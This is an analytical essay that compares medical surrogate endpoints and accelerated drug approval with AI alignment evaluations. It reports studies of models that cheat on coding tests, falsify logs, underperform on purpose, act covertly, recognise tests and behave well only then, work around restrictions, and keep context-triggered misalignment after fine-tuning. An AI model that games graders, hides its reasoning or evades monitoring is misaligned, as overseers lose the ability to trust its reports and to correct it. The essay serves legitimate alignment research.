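The combination nearly tripled the response rate but did not clearly delay progression or death, which makes it a strong example of why tumour response alone is weak evidence. The process worked much as Congress intended, with removal just over two years after approval.

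The removal may still have been a mistake for some patients. The hazard ratio for death is compatible with a useful benefit, and 38% of patients on the combination were alive after 30 months, compared with 27% on chemotherapy. Severe side effects were also somewhat less common on the combination (46% against 55%). KRYSTAL-10 tested the combination as a second treatment, but the FDA had approved it for patients who had already tried all three of the usual chemotherapy drugs. For those patients, the alternative is not the chemotherapy used in the trial.

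In November 2026 the FDA refused to approve ivonescimab, an antibody for lung cancer. The HARMONi trial had tested it with chemotherapy in patients whose cancer had a mutation in the *EGFR* gene and had stopped responding to targeted drugs. Median progression-free survival was 6.8 months with ivonescimab and 4.4 months without it. Median overall survival was 16.8 months with ivonescimab and 14.0 months without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). According to OncLive's *FDA Issues CRL to Ivonescimab Plus Chemo* (2026), the FDA concluded that the gain in progression-free survival did not justify approval without a significant gain in overall survival. Serious side effects from treatment were nearly twice as common with ivonescimab (28% against 15%).

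Unlike in BELLINI, survival in HARMONi looked better on the drug. The width of the confidence interval suggests that the trial had about 260 deaths. If ivonescimab cuts the death rate by 21%, as the trial estimated, a trial with that many deaths has only about a 47% chance of reaching significance. A later analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.78 with an interval of 0.62 to 0.98, which excludes 1. But if companies could keep analysing a trial until the result became significant, more useless drugs would pass.

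The refusal is defensible, since Summit, the company seeking approval, had made survival one of the trial's two main measures and the trial missed it. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) describes the decision as a refusal to overlook that failure. However, by applying its rules consistently, the FDA may well be keeping patients from a drug that would extend their lives by a few months.

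The FDA also seems to want more than a response rate from an early study. In September 2026 Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for ifinatamab deruxtecan in small cell lung cancer. Tumours had shrunk in 48% of 137 patients, but the FDA had indicated that such phase 2 data did not meet the requirements for accelerated approval, according to OncLive's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC* (2026). The phase 3 trial, which measures survival, should have its main results in 2028. In 2024 the FDA had accepted a 34% response rate for adagrasib plus cetuximab, but the comparison is loose because the cancers and the alternative treatments differ.

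The FDA still grants accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. It granted one for camizestrant in breast cancer in September (*FDA grants accelerated approval to camizestrant combination for HR+ metastatic breast cancer*, The Cancer Letter, 2026) and later granted another for head and neck cancer (*FDA approves Rybrevant Faspro as dual-targeted therapy*, The Cancer Letter, 2026).

### How much error is acceptable

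Hardly anyone in the dispute wants to abolish accelerated approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from patient groups, companies, insurers and other organisations. The interviewees broadly agreed that some drugs approved this way will fail, but disagreed about how many failures to accept. They unanimously rejected approving drugs on safety alone, because companies would then have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

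Suppose a fraction *p* of patients take a drug that works and gain *B* from having it early, while the others lose *H* through side effects or missing a better treatment. Early access helps on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

With the 45% from Naci's study, early access is worthwhile as long as the average harm is less than about four fifths of the average benefit. *H* may be small for a dying patient with no other treatment, and patient groups can reasonably accept a low success rate. *H* is larger for a patient who would give up an effective treatment, or for a pregnant woman who feels well. The formula leaves out the money that insurers could have spent on other care. It also leaves out critics' main worry, that early approval may prevent anyone from learning whether the drug works.

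People disagreed about the results of the confirmatory trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in boys. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parents pointed to gains in how quickly the boys could stand up and run, which they said mattered to them. The FDA granted regular approval for boys who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

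Several patients then died of liver failure. The FDA demanded that the company, Sarepta, stop shipping the treatment. After families protested, the agency let shipments resume for boys who could walk. Families are entitled to decide whether a risk is worth taking, but the trial was not designed to test the improvements they valued. Without better evidence, they can't tell how much benefit to expect in return for the risk.

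### Who pays for a mistake

When a surrogate wrongly predicts that a drug will help, patients bear the medical risk, patients and insurers pay for the drug, and the company keeps the revenue it earned before withdrawal. In Naci's study, about 30,000 Medicare patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that many doctors don't know a drug's approval status or don't tell patients that its benefit is unconfirmed, so some patients take the risk unknowingly.

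Insurers want companies to charge less until a trial confirms the benefit. Some restrict access, and Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for the first 18 months. This protects the insurer from paying for drugs that turn out not to work, but it also denies patients early access to those that do, which is the purpose of the rule. A lower initial price would share the risk better, though it would make the drugs less attractive to develop, especially for small companies.

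Companies say that most of them act in good faith and that the FDA is becoming unpredictable. They also doubt that giving insurers more evidence would lead to better coverage. Patient groups object to high prices and to the restrictions that insurers impose in response. One patient representative told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that a late confirmatory trial can feel "like a broken promise".

### Whether confirmation happens

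Critics worry less about the failures than about whether anyone discovers them. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, Edward Cliff, who worked on the 2024 *JAMA* study, said that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then has more trouble getting trials finished or removing the drug. His co-author Ian Liu argues in RAPS that after conversion a company has little incentive to measure clinical outcomes, since the result might be negative. If the FDA converts an approval based on tumour response, the survival trial may never take place.

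New drugs in general are also being approved on less evidence than before. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug has been one. One good trial can be enough, but it leaves more for later trials to establish.

The 2022 reforms have dealt with part of this problem. The FDA can now insist on a trial before approval and remove a failed drug within months, but it does not have to use these powers. In 2016 it granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen, another of Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne, which raised the missing muscle protein to less than 1% of normal. Senior FDA staff had thought that 10% was the lowest level that might help. Ten years later the company was still selling eteplirsen without confirmatory results. In November 2025 it published trial results for two similar drugs, neither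 of which had significantly improved the boys' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. The company said it would seek regular approval for both drugs anyway.

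## The argument from surrogate endpoints to alignment research

A drug's confirmatory trial may finish years late, but everyone knows what it has to measure. AI developers also judge their work by quick measurements, but nobody can run a confirmatory trial for part of what they care about.

The main AI systems today are language models, which first learn from huge amounts of text. Developers then train them to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth. An alignment evaluation scores how often a model behaves as intended. In the simplest kind, the model answers a fixed list of questions. In automated auditing, a second model sets up a scenario, such as a threat to shut the first model down, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then grades the conversation. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude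 models, calls automated auditing "the best alignment metric we have to date", though he also considers it very imperfect.

### Training methods as drugs, scores as markers

In the comparison with medicine, a training method plays the part of a drug, and an evaluation score plays the part of a marker.

| Medicine | AI alignment |
| --- | --- |
| Drug | Training method |
| Marker | Score on an alignment evaluation |
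| Clinical outcome | How models behave outside the test |
| Trial | Comparison of a model trained with the method and one trained without it |
| Trials of many drugs | Comparisons of many training methods |

A thousand answers from one model are like a thousand patients in one trial. They can show precisely how much a training method changed the score. But researchers need to compare many methods to find out whether those that raise the score more also improve behaviour more, just as statisticians need many trials to establish trial-level surrogacy.

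The clinical outcome has two counterparts in alignment research, and much of the disagreement about fast feedback comes from confusing them. The near outcome is how the same model behaves in ordinary use, which its developer can observe within weeks. The later outcome, which nobody can observe in advance, is how more capable models will behave when the stakes are high, for example when they do most of a company's research or could resist being shut down.

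OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how quickly developers can learn about the near outcome. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one sometimes worked around it, and the company's existing evaluations had not caught this. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. In the several weeks since, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. By comparison, CAST took almost two years to discover that its drugs were killing people.

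### The case for fast feedback

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that alignment researchers should practise on existing models. Engineers usually learn by building prototypes, and some models already contained knowledge that their supervisors lacked. GPT-3, an early language model, was trained on a vast amount of text about illness, but by default it imitated a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Getting it to give its best advice would be a small version of the later problem of supervising systems with more knowledge than any person.

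Cotra's most concrete proposal was "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than experts. The less expert group trains the model, using whatever tools the researchers can devise, and the experts only judge the result. Their judgment gives the experiment an outcome measure as well as a score, so researchers can tell whether a method of supervision worked or only appeared to. Cotra accepted that this might not help with a model that behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise. But she expected milder versions of that problem to appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

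The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. They can check some of it with experiments or formal proofs. He is optimistic about handing that part to AI systems, because science has a good record where such checks exist. For the rest, people can only think hard about whether an idea is right. He hopes that progress on the first kind will help with the second. For example, if researchers can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test whether its ability carries over to level 2. The result is some evidence about whether ability will also carry over to level 3. Carlsmith notes that this fails if the model is deliberately manipulating the evidence.

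AI companies make a similar case. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which the company learns from gradual releases as well as from theory. OpenAI no longer expects AI to become transformative in a single moment. It concludes, in a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that gradual progress has let researchers iterate instead of having to succeed on the first try.

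Leike's essay gives the most specific evidence. Early in 2025, he wrote an internal memo because he was worried about models that cheated on programming tests and deceived people. Over the next six months, successive Claude models did much better in automated audits, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data essentially eliminated one failure, in which a model takes harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid being replaced.

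His plan also makes the later outcome less remote by dividing the work into small steps. Researchers would first build a model about as good as they are at alignment research, rather than try to align a superintelligence directly. They could still read and check this model's work, and it would help them with the next model. A commenter on the essay objects that copies of one model, or of a few similar ones, would tend to make the same mistakes and so could not correct each other as rival research groups do. The objection is serious because the plan depends on people noticing errors while they still understand the work.

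### Where trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that trial and error works in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he argues that if it also works for alignment, humanity will probably be fine, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the ways it could fail. These include sudden jumps in ability and deliberate deception by a model, but he also describes several less exotic ones.

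Correcting visible problems can hide the rest. Programmers who are rewarded for reducing the number of error messages, for example, may stop the software from reporting errors. Wentworth thinks that training models on people's ratings has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. In one experiment, a model that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

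Another is not knowing what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory engine test would have confirmed this. The damage to people's brains appeared only after decades of large-scale use. Of his examples, this is the closest to a surrogate failure, because the additive improved what engineers measured but caused harm by another route.

Finally, trial and error favours goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which message persuades a voter, but it can't easily test which one helps the voter decide well. Wentworth takes this argument from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

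One commenter replied that Wentworth had set up a false choice, because trial and error can work to different degrees, and training on ratings might improve matters enough. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, since customers complain about them, so extra research on those problems adds little. That is a reasonable argument about how researchers should spend their time, but it doesn't show that feedback from present models is uninformative. Wentworth also puts the chance that trial and error fails for human-level AI close to 100%. His examples show how it could fail, but they don't justify that much confidence. How well trial and error works also depends partly on developers, who can increase capabilities in smaller steps and limit what new models can access.

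### The argument in four premises

The medical record suggests a more modest argument than Wentworth's:

1. Developers and researchers judge progress in alignment largely by scores on present models.
2. The score is not the outcome that matters.
3. Training can raise the score by routes that bypass the outcome.
4. Nobody has validated the link between score and outcome across training methods, at least for the later outcome.

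So a rising score does not by itself show progress towards safe behaviour in later models.

Several authors have drawn parts of the medical comparison. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites surrogate endpoints to argue that a safety test supports claims about real harm only if it predicts that harm in the setting that matters. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies trial-level surrogacy to changes in AI products. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) uses ideas from surrogate outcomes and the phases of drug trials to structure tests of medical language models. These three works are mainly about how systems perform once people use them. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* considers more capable future systems and compares studying today's models to studying human medicine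 only in mice, but that comparison concerns the test subjects rather than the marker. None of these works treats training methods as drugs and the behaviour of later models as the clinical outcome, so they can't be cited as authority for the four-premise argument.

### Whether developers judge progress by scores

The first premise is mostly true of present models. Leike's main evidence of progress is audit scores, although he says other tests and users' impressions agree with them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner go further and make scores the target, by having AI systems propose training methods and data to improve results on several public safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, the best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

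However, hardly any of the optimists claim that such scores settle the later problem. Leike writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. He expects work on models beyond human understanding to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, likewise argues that most current models are pretty well aligned but that the hard part remains. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models are improving on several measures, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, expresses fairly little concern about today's failures because the industry can observe and work on them, but calls for better methods before AI systems start building their successors.

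The argument is therefore weak as a criticism of what these researchers believe, but stronger as a criticism of the habit of relying on scores. If scores are the easiest way to show progress, researchers will tend to choose problems that have scores, and outsiders may take a good score as a broader assurance than the researchers intended.

### How far a score is from the outcome

The second premise is true almost by definition for the later outcome, because the test examines one model and the outcome concerns another. For the near outcome, a good test could come very close to real use. How close depends on three conditions that Kaur sets out: the test must be large enough to detect the harm, its inputs must resemble those in real use, and passing must reflect a general property of the model, not just familiarity with that kind of test.

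The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at some rate *p* or at half that rate. If the model gives no harmful answers to *n* independent prompts, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark called AdvBench:

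| Higher harm rate | Effect of 520 harmless answers on the odds of that rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Divides them by about 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Divides them by about 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Leaves them almost unchanged |

A clean result is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1 in 70,000. Rare failures still matter in use, because a model that answers 10 million requests a day and fails once in 100,000 would produce 100 harmful answers daily. The small marker trial that could miss a doubling of deaths has the same problem, although a developer with millions of users will see the failures much sooner than a drug company would.

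More prompts don't help much if the other two conditions fail. Kaur points out that a model that recognises a test may adopt a single strategy throughout, so thousands of answers may reveal little more than that strategy. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a broad test of a model's tendencies is valid only if the results carry over to other situations and other "scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and act. With OpenAI's long-running model, for example, a change in the setting exposed behaviour that older tests had missed.

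Researchers can't detect this gap from a high score alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that they can identify a divergence between a measure and its target only if they measure the target independently. They can do that for behaviour in use, but not for the later outcome.

### How much a rising score should count

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the words "by itself" are important. A score can fall well short of proof and still be useful evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a new training method will make later models safer. If it will, the score on a present model rises 90% of the time. How much the researcher learns from a rise then depends on how often useless methods also raise the score:

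| Share of useless methods that raise the score | Chance that the method helps, after the score rises |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last case, the rise carries no information. Optimists and pessimists about fast feedback can agree on all four premises but still disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Medical researchers estimate these error rates from completed outcome trials. For later models, alignment researchers have to rely on judgement, or on substitutes such as sandwiching. If the third premise is true, as some experiments on training already suggest, the 10% row is too optimistic for at least some tests.

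### How AI differs from medicine

The most obvious difference is that AI experiments cost little to repeat. A developer can train the same starting model in two ways, give both versions identical prompts and see which individual responses differ, while no randomised drug trial can show which individual patients' outcomes the drug changed. The low cost should make it much easier to study many training methods and learn how well scores predict behaviour in use.

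Repeating a test doesn't provide evidence about the later outcome, though, and it can make the test less trustworthy. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model during training, looking for the cause of any misalignment, returning to an earlier stage of training, and trying again until no warning signs remain. It acknowledges that each round selects for models that can pass the audit. It suggests that developers might safely run thousands of rounds if they have many excellent and varied tests, but that even a few rounds could end in failure if they have only two or three.

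A simple calculation shows why the number of failed attempts matters. Suppose the audit catches 90% of misaligned models and passes every aligned one:

| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Share of passing models that are misaligned |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

If attempts are independent, trying again doesn't change these figures. But a developer who needed dozens of attempts has good reason to think the true situation is nearer the bottom row, and so should have much less trust in the model that finally passed than in one that passed on the first attempt. If the repairs also teach models to avoid the signs the audit looks for, the audit will catch fewer than 90% and the figures will be worse.

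Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Leike reports that Anthropic did this to estimate how much evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) affected its results. Anthropic found a set of training data that caused much of this awareness in one model and removed it. The finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks awareness explains only a small part of the progress. This is encouraging, and cardiologists had nothing comparable for extra heartbeats. But a reading of internal activity is another marker, and developers need separate evidence that it predicts behaviour. It can still help if it fails in different circumstances from the score.

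Failures are often reversible too. OpenAI could pause its model and change it, while the CAST investigators could only stop the drugs. Reversibility justifies taking more risk with a current model that has limited access, but it is much less reassuring for a system that people depend on or that can prevent its own withdrawal. Karnofsky compares this problem to that of King Lear, who had to judge his daughters by how they behaved before he gave them his kingdom. A developer can stage a test in which a model seems to have that sort of power, but a capable model may recognise the test and change its behaviour, whereas extra heartbeats and cholesterol don't change because a trial is measuring them.

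Defenders of fast feedback can also object that CAST and torcetrapib are a selected sample, since people remember them because they went wrong and pay less attention to surrogates that worked, such as blood pressure. This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes that scores are usually misleading. Even the weak correlations that Prasad's group found for many cancer surrogates don't show how often alignment scores mislead. But the successes are a selected sample as well. Doctors know that blood pressure and viral load are good surrogates because investigators eventually counted strokes and deaths. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often use surrogates to apply evidence from one trial to a different population. Applying evidence from present models to much more capable ones is a large step of the same kind, and no one has completed a trial on the more capable models.

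### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers know the general problem as Goodhart's law, often put as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide it into four kinds, which fit many of the medical failures:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Medical example | Counterpart in alignment |
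| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck | Patients on placebo who seemed to respond because their extra beats varied from day to day | Releasing the best-scoring of many versions of a model |
| Extremal | The relationship breaks down outside the range where people observed it | Possibly HDL, which some drugs raised far above normal levels | Applying what held for weaker models to much stronger ones |
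| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal | Interleukin-2, which raised CD4 counts without helping patients | Training on material that closely resembles the test |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A company that prefers a drug that shrinks tumours to one that extends life | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |

The regressional kind is unavoidable but comparatively mild. If half of the variation in scores between versions of a model is noise, a version that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, really only about 5 points above it. That is still a gain, but the other kinds can turn it into a loss. Torcetrapib doesn't quite match any of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal diagrams, because the drug harmed patients by a separate route.

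Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when improving an incomplete measure does harm. In one example, the true value is the sum of two qualities, *x* and *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Someone measures only *x* and makes it as large as possible.

If both qualities start at 2, the true value is 4. At first there are spare resources, so *x* can rise to 4 while *y* stays at 2, and the true value reaches 6. After that, *x* can rise only if *y* falls. The process ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, so the true value is 4.25, only slightly higher than at the start. If both qualities start at 3, the process ends at the same point, and the true value falls from 6 to 4.25.

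In this example, raising *x* helps at first and later does harm, but *x* rises the whole time, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, makes the related point that even if a measure correlates with its target, the next improvement in the measure may not improve the target. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training on a family of measures, each with its own acceptable level, instead of one. That would solve the problem in Neth's example if one of the measures covered *y*, but someone would have to think of *y* first.

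### Screening ideas and licensing releases

How much validation a score needs depends on the decision it supports. AI developers can distinguish between screening an idea and approving a release, much as drug developers distinguish between phase 2 and phase 3 trials.

Suppose automated researchers propose 1,000 training methods, of which 20 help. An evaluation passes 80% of the useful ones and 5% of the useless ones, leaving 16 useful methods and 49 useless ones. The evaluation is excellent for screening, since it cuts the number of methods that need further testing by more than nine tenths while losing four useful ones. But it is a poor basis for deciding which methods to adopt, because three quarters of those that pass don't work.

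Screening can discard a method that works in a way the test doesn't measure. A test of bacterial killing, for example, would have led researchers to discard gamma-interferon. If the automated researchers see the scores and keep revising their proposals, the share of useless methods that pass will probably rise above 5%, so developers need some tests that the automated researchers have never seen.

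A limited, closely watched release can serve as the follow-up for the near outcome. It resembles accelerated approval, but a developer can withdraw a model immediately, whereas the FDA takes months to withdraw a drug's approval if the company objects. Schultzberg proposes a formal version for product changes, in which a change's score determines whether to ship it, drop it or test it on users first. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) also recommends monitoring after release, and describes how reports of medical devices failing patients of some races led to new guidelines on whom early trials should include. OpenAI similarly turned its model's failures into tests, but unlike a drug company, it decided for itself when the model was ready to return.

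Developers have to decide before they can follow up the later outcome in this way. They can give each new model a little more freedom than the last and watch what it does, which is the best reason to prefer small steps. But good behaviour with limited freedom is again a surrogate for behaviour with more. A developer may eventually have to decide whether to give a model power that people could not take back, and no earlier release will have tested exactly that.

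## Training that improves an alignment score by another route

The four-premise argument assumes that training can raise an alignment score without improving the outcome, and researchers can test this on present models. They train a model until it does well on a standard test, then change the circumstances and see whether the good behaviour lasts. Several experiments of this kind have found misbehaviour that the standard test missed. Unlike CAST, which counted deaths, none of these experiments counted real harm. Each used another test in place of the outcome, at best one closer to some particular kind of use.

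### Fixes that work only for some prompts

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write code with security flaws. The models also gave dangerous medical advice, lied and praised Nazis, although the new examples contained only code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They usually measure it by repeatedly asking the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model judge the answers.

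*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless conversations afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour look permitted or expected. The instruction is meant to make the model less likely to learn to behave badly in general.

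All three remedies greatly reduced bad answers to the standard questions, often to almost none. But when the researchers made the prompts resemble the bad training data, for instance by asking for answers in a code format, some of the misbehaviour returned:

| Model and training | Bad answers to standard questions | Bad answers when prompts resembled the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code and 80% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
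| GPT-4o, 90% flawed code and 10% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | close to 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code that users requested for teaching | close to 0 | 7.1% |

(The last row is a relative of inoculation prompting, with many different explanations in place of one fixed instruction.)

Ordinary prompts can bring back the misbehaviour. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no bad answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

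The remedies did some good. With no remedy, GPT-4o gave bad answers to about 20% of the standard questions and 65% of prompts that suggested coding. Mixing in harmless chats seems to have cut misbehaviour in coding contexts by only roughly 60%, even though it had almost disappeared on the standard questions. The prompts in the two sets of experiments may not be exactly comparable. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41% in coding contexts, which is about ten times the rate on standard questions but still small.

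Inoculation prompting had the most worrying result. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a few thousand examples, 90 of which gave personal details matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same format as those 90 examples. When the training prompts included an inoculating instruction, the model almost never made the claim afterwards, but it did so nearly every time the researchers put the instruction back into the prompt. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also revived the persona. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction left far fewer ways to bring the persona back.

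Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to particular contexts. The remedies mostly remove the general one. This is like the first explanation of CAST, in which extra heartbeats were a sign of damage rather than a cause of death. Bad answers to the standard questions are a sign of what the model has learned, and training can remove those answers without removing everything it learned. Nothing suggests that mixing and later chat training left the models worse than no remedy would have, so they have no counterpart to CAST's extra deaths. Inoculation is a little more like torcetrapib, because it improved behaviour in most contexts and made it worse in one. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how often that context occurs in real use, which nobody measured.

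These experiments were small and artificial, with models trained on deliberately bad examples and judged by other models. The effect also shrank as the training became more realistic. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, bad answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, they fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning.

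In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one mid-sized model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first about 40 safe examples seemed to cure it and to protect the model against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent cure disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

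Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. That seems right, though they studied one model and mainly one dataset. Their result weakens confident claims about how easily misalignment appears or disappears, but it supports the argument about scores, since a feature as superficial as answer length had produced much of the apparent improvement.

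### Safety training on chats and behaviour on agent tasks

Anthropic found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. Its *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), as Dubiński and colleagues summarise it, studied models that had learned during training to get high scores on programming tasks by cheating. These models also misbehaved in other ways. Anthropic gave them standard safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-style prompts. Misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

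The 70% is the highest figure across several tests, and it is the share of the earlier misbehaviour that remained after safety training, not the share of all the model's actions. A test on which the model misbehaved 10% of the time before safety training and 7% afterwards would also give 70%. The misbehaviour probably persisted because the model learned to behave well in the kind of situation that the safety training covered. Here the researchers could find the gap because they had thought to include agent tasks.

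The chat training improved behaviour in chats, and there is no sign that it worsened behaviour in agent tasks, so HbA1c is a better comparison than CAST or torcetrapib. HbA1c is a good surrogate for damage to small blood vessels and a poor one for heart attacks. Similarly, a chat score may be a good guide to behaviour in chats, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of alignment in general.

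Anthropic also found that inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, and it has begun using the method to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues got a much weaker result. They suggest that Anthropic's models did better partly because they learned from their own attempts, reasoned in writing throughout, and were only cheating on code, which is less extreme than impersonating Hitler. But Anthropic tested the models without the inoculating instruction, so it could have missed a remaining tendency to misbehave that was tied to that instruction.

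### Anti-scheming training

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly, for example by lying about their work or secretly breaking rules. They trained the models to reason about a written set of principles before acting. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests that differed from the training.

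The models also became more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, said that some of the alignment training had at least doubled this awareness. It rose even though the researchers had filtered out training examples that mentioned being tested.

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse when it doesn't recognise one, so the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to see how much this mattered. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being tested and let the model continue, and less common when they inserted such passages from the model's own reasoning elsewhere. Awareness of being tested therefore caused some of the good behaviour. Hobbhahn described the effect as clear but far from the whole explanation, and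 gave no figure for its share.

A rough calculation suggests that openly stated test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. Suppose that o3 mentioned being tested in 20% of its attempts before training and 40% afterwards, and that it never acted covertly in those attempts. If nothing else changed, covert actions would fall from 13% to 9.75%. To bring them down to 0.4%, o3 would have had to recognise the test in about 97.5% of attempts. So either training really changed the model's behaviour, or the model usually recognised the tests without saying so. Editing the written reasoning can't show which, because it may leave unstated recognition in place.

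This is more like a patient who takes his tablets only in the week before a blood test than like either drug trial. The tablets work and his result looks good, but on most days he doesn't take them.

### Later work on reasoning about tests and graders

Two of the researchers, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, followed this up for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning, beyond the scenario a model has been given, about how someone might score or supervise it. This is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about what will earn a high score without deciding whether it is being tested.

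An early part of o3's training, before any safety training, aimed only to make the model more capable and included no alignment exercises. Over this period, o3 went from showing explicit awareness of alignment tests in 2% of its attempts at those tests to showing it in 20.6%. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the wider increase in metagaming, because metagaming also rose on a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

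They then compared the model at the end of this stage with the version of o3 that OpenAI released:

| Test | Attempts with metagaming | Attempts with misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

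OpenAI can't yet tell whether the large improvement in the first row means the model had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. The second row is the closest parallel to torcetrapib in these experiments, because the later training apparently fixed one kind of misbehaviour while another became more common. The comparison is loose, since the released model differs from the earlier version in all the training that came between, and no one randomly assigned models to a particular part of it. Averaging the two tests would have hidden the increase in the second row, because the average fell from about 48% to 6%.

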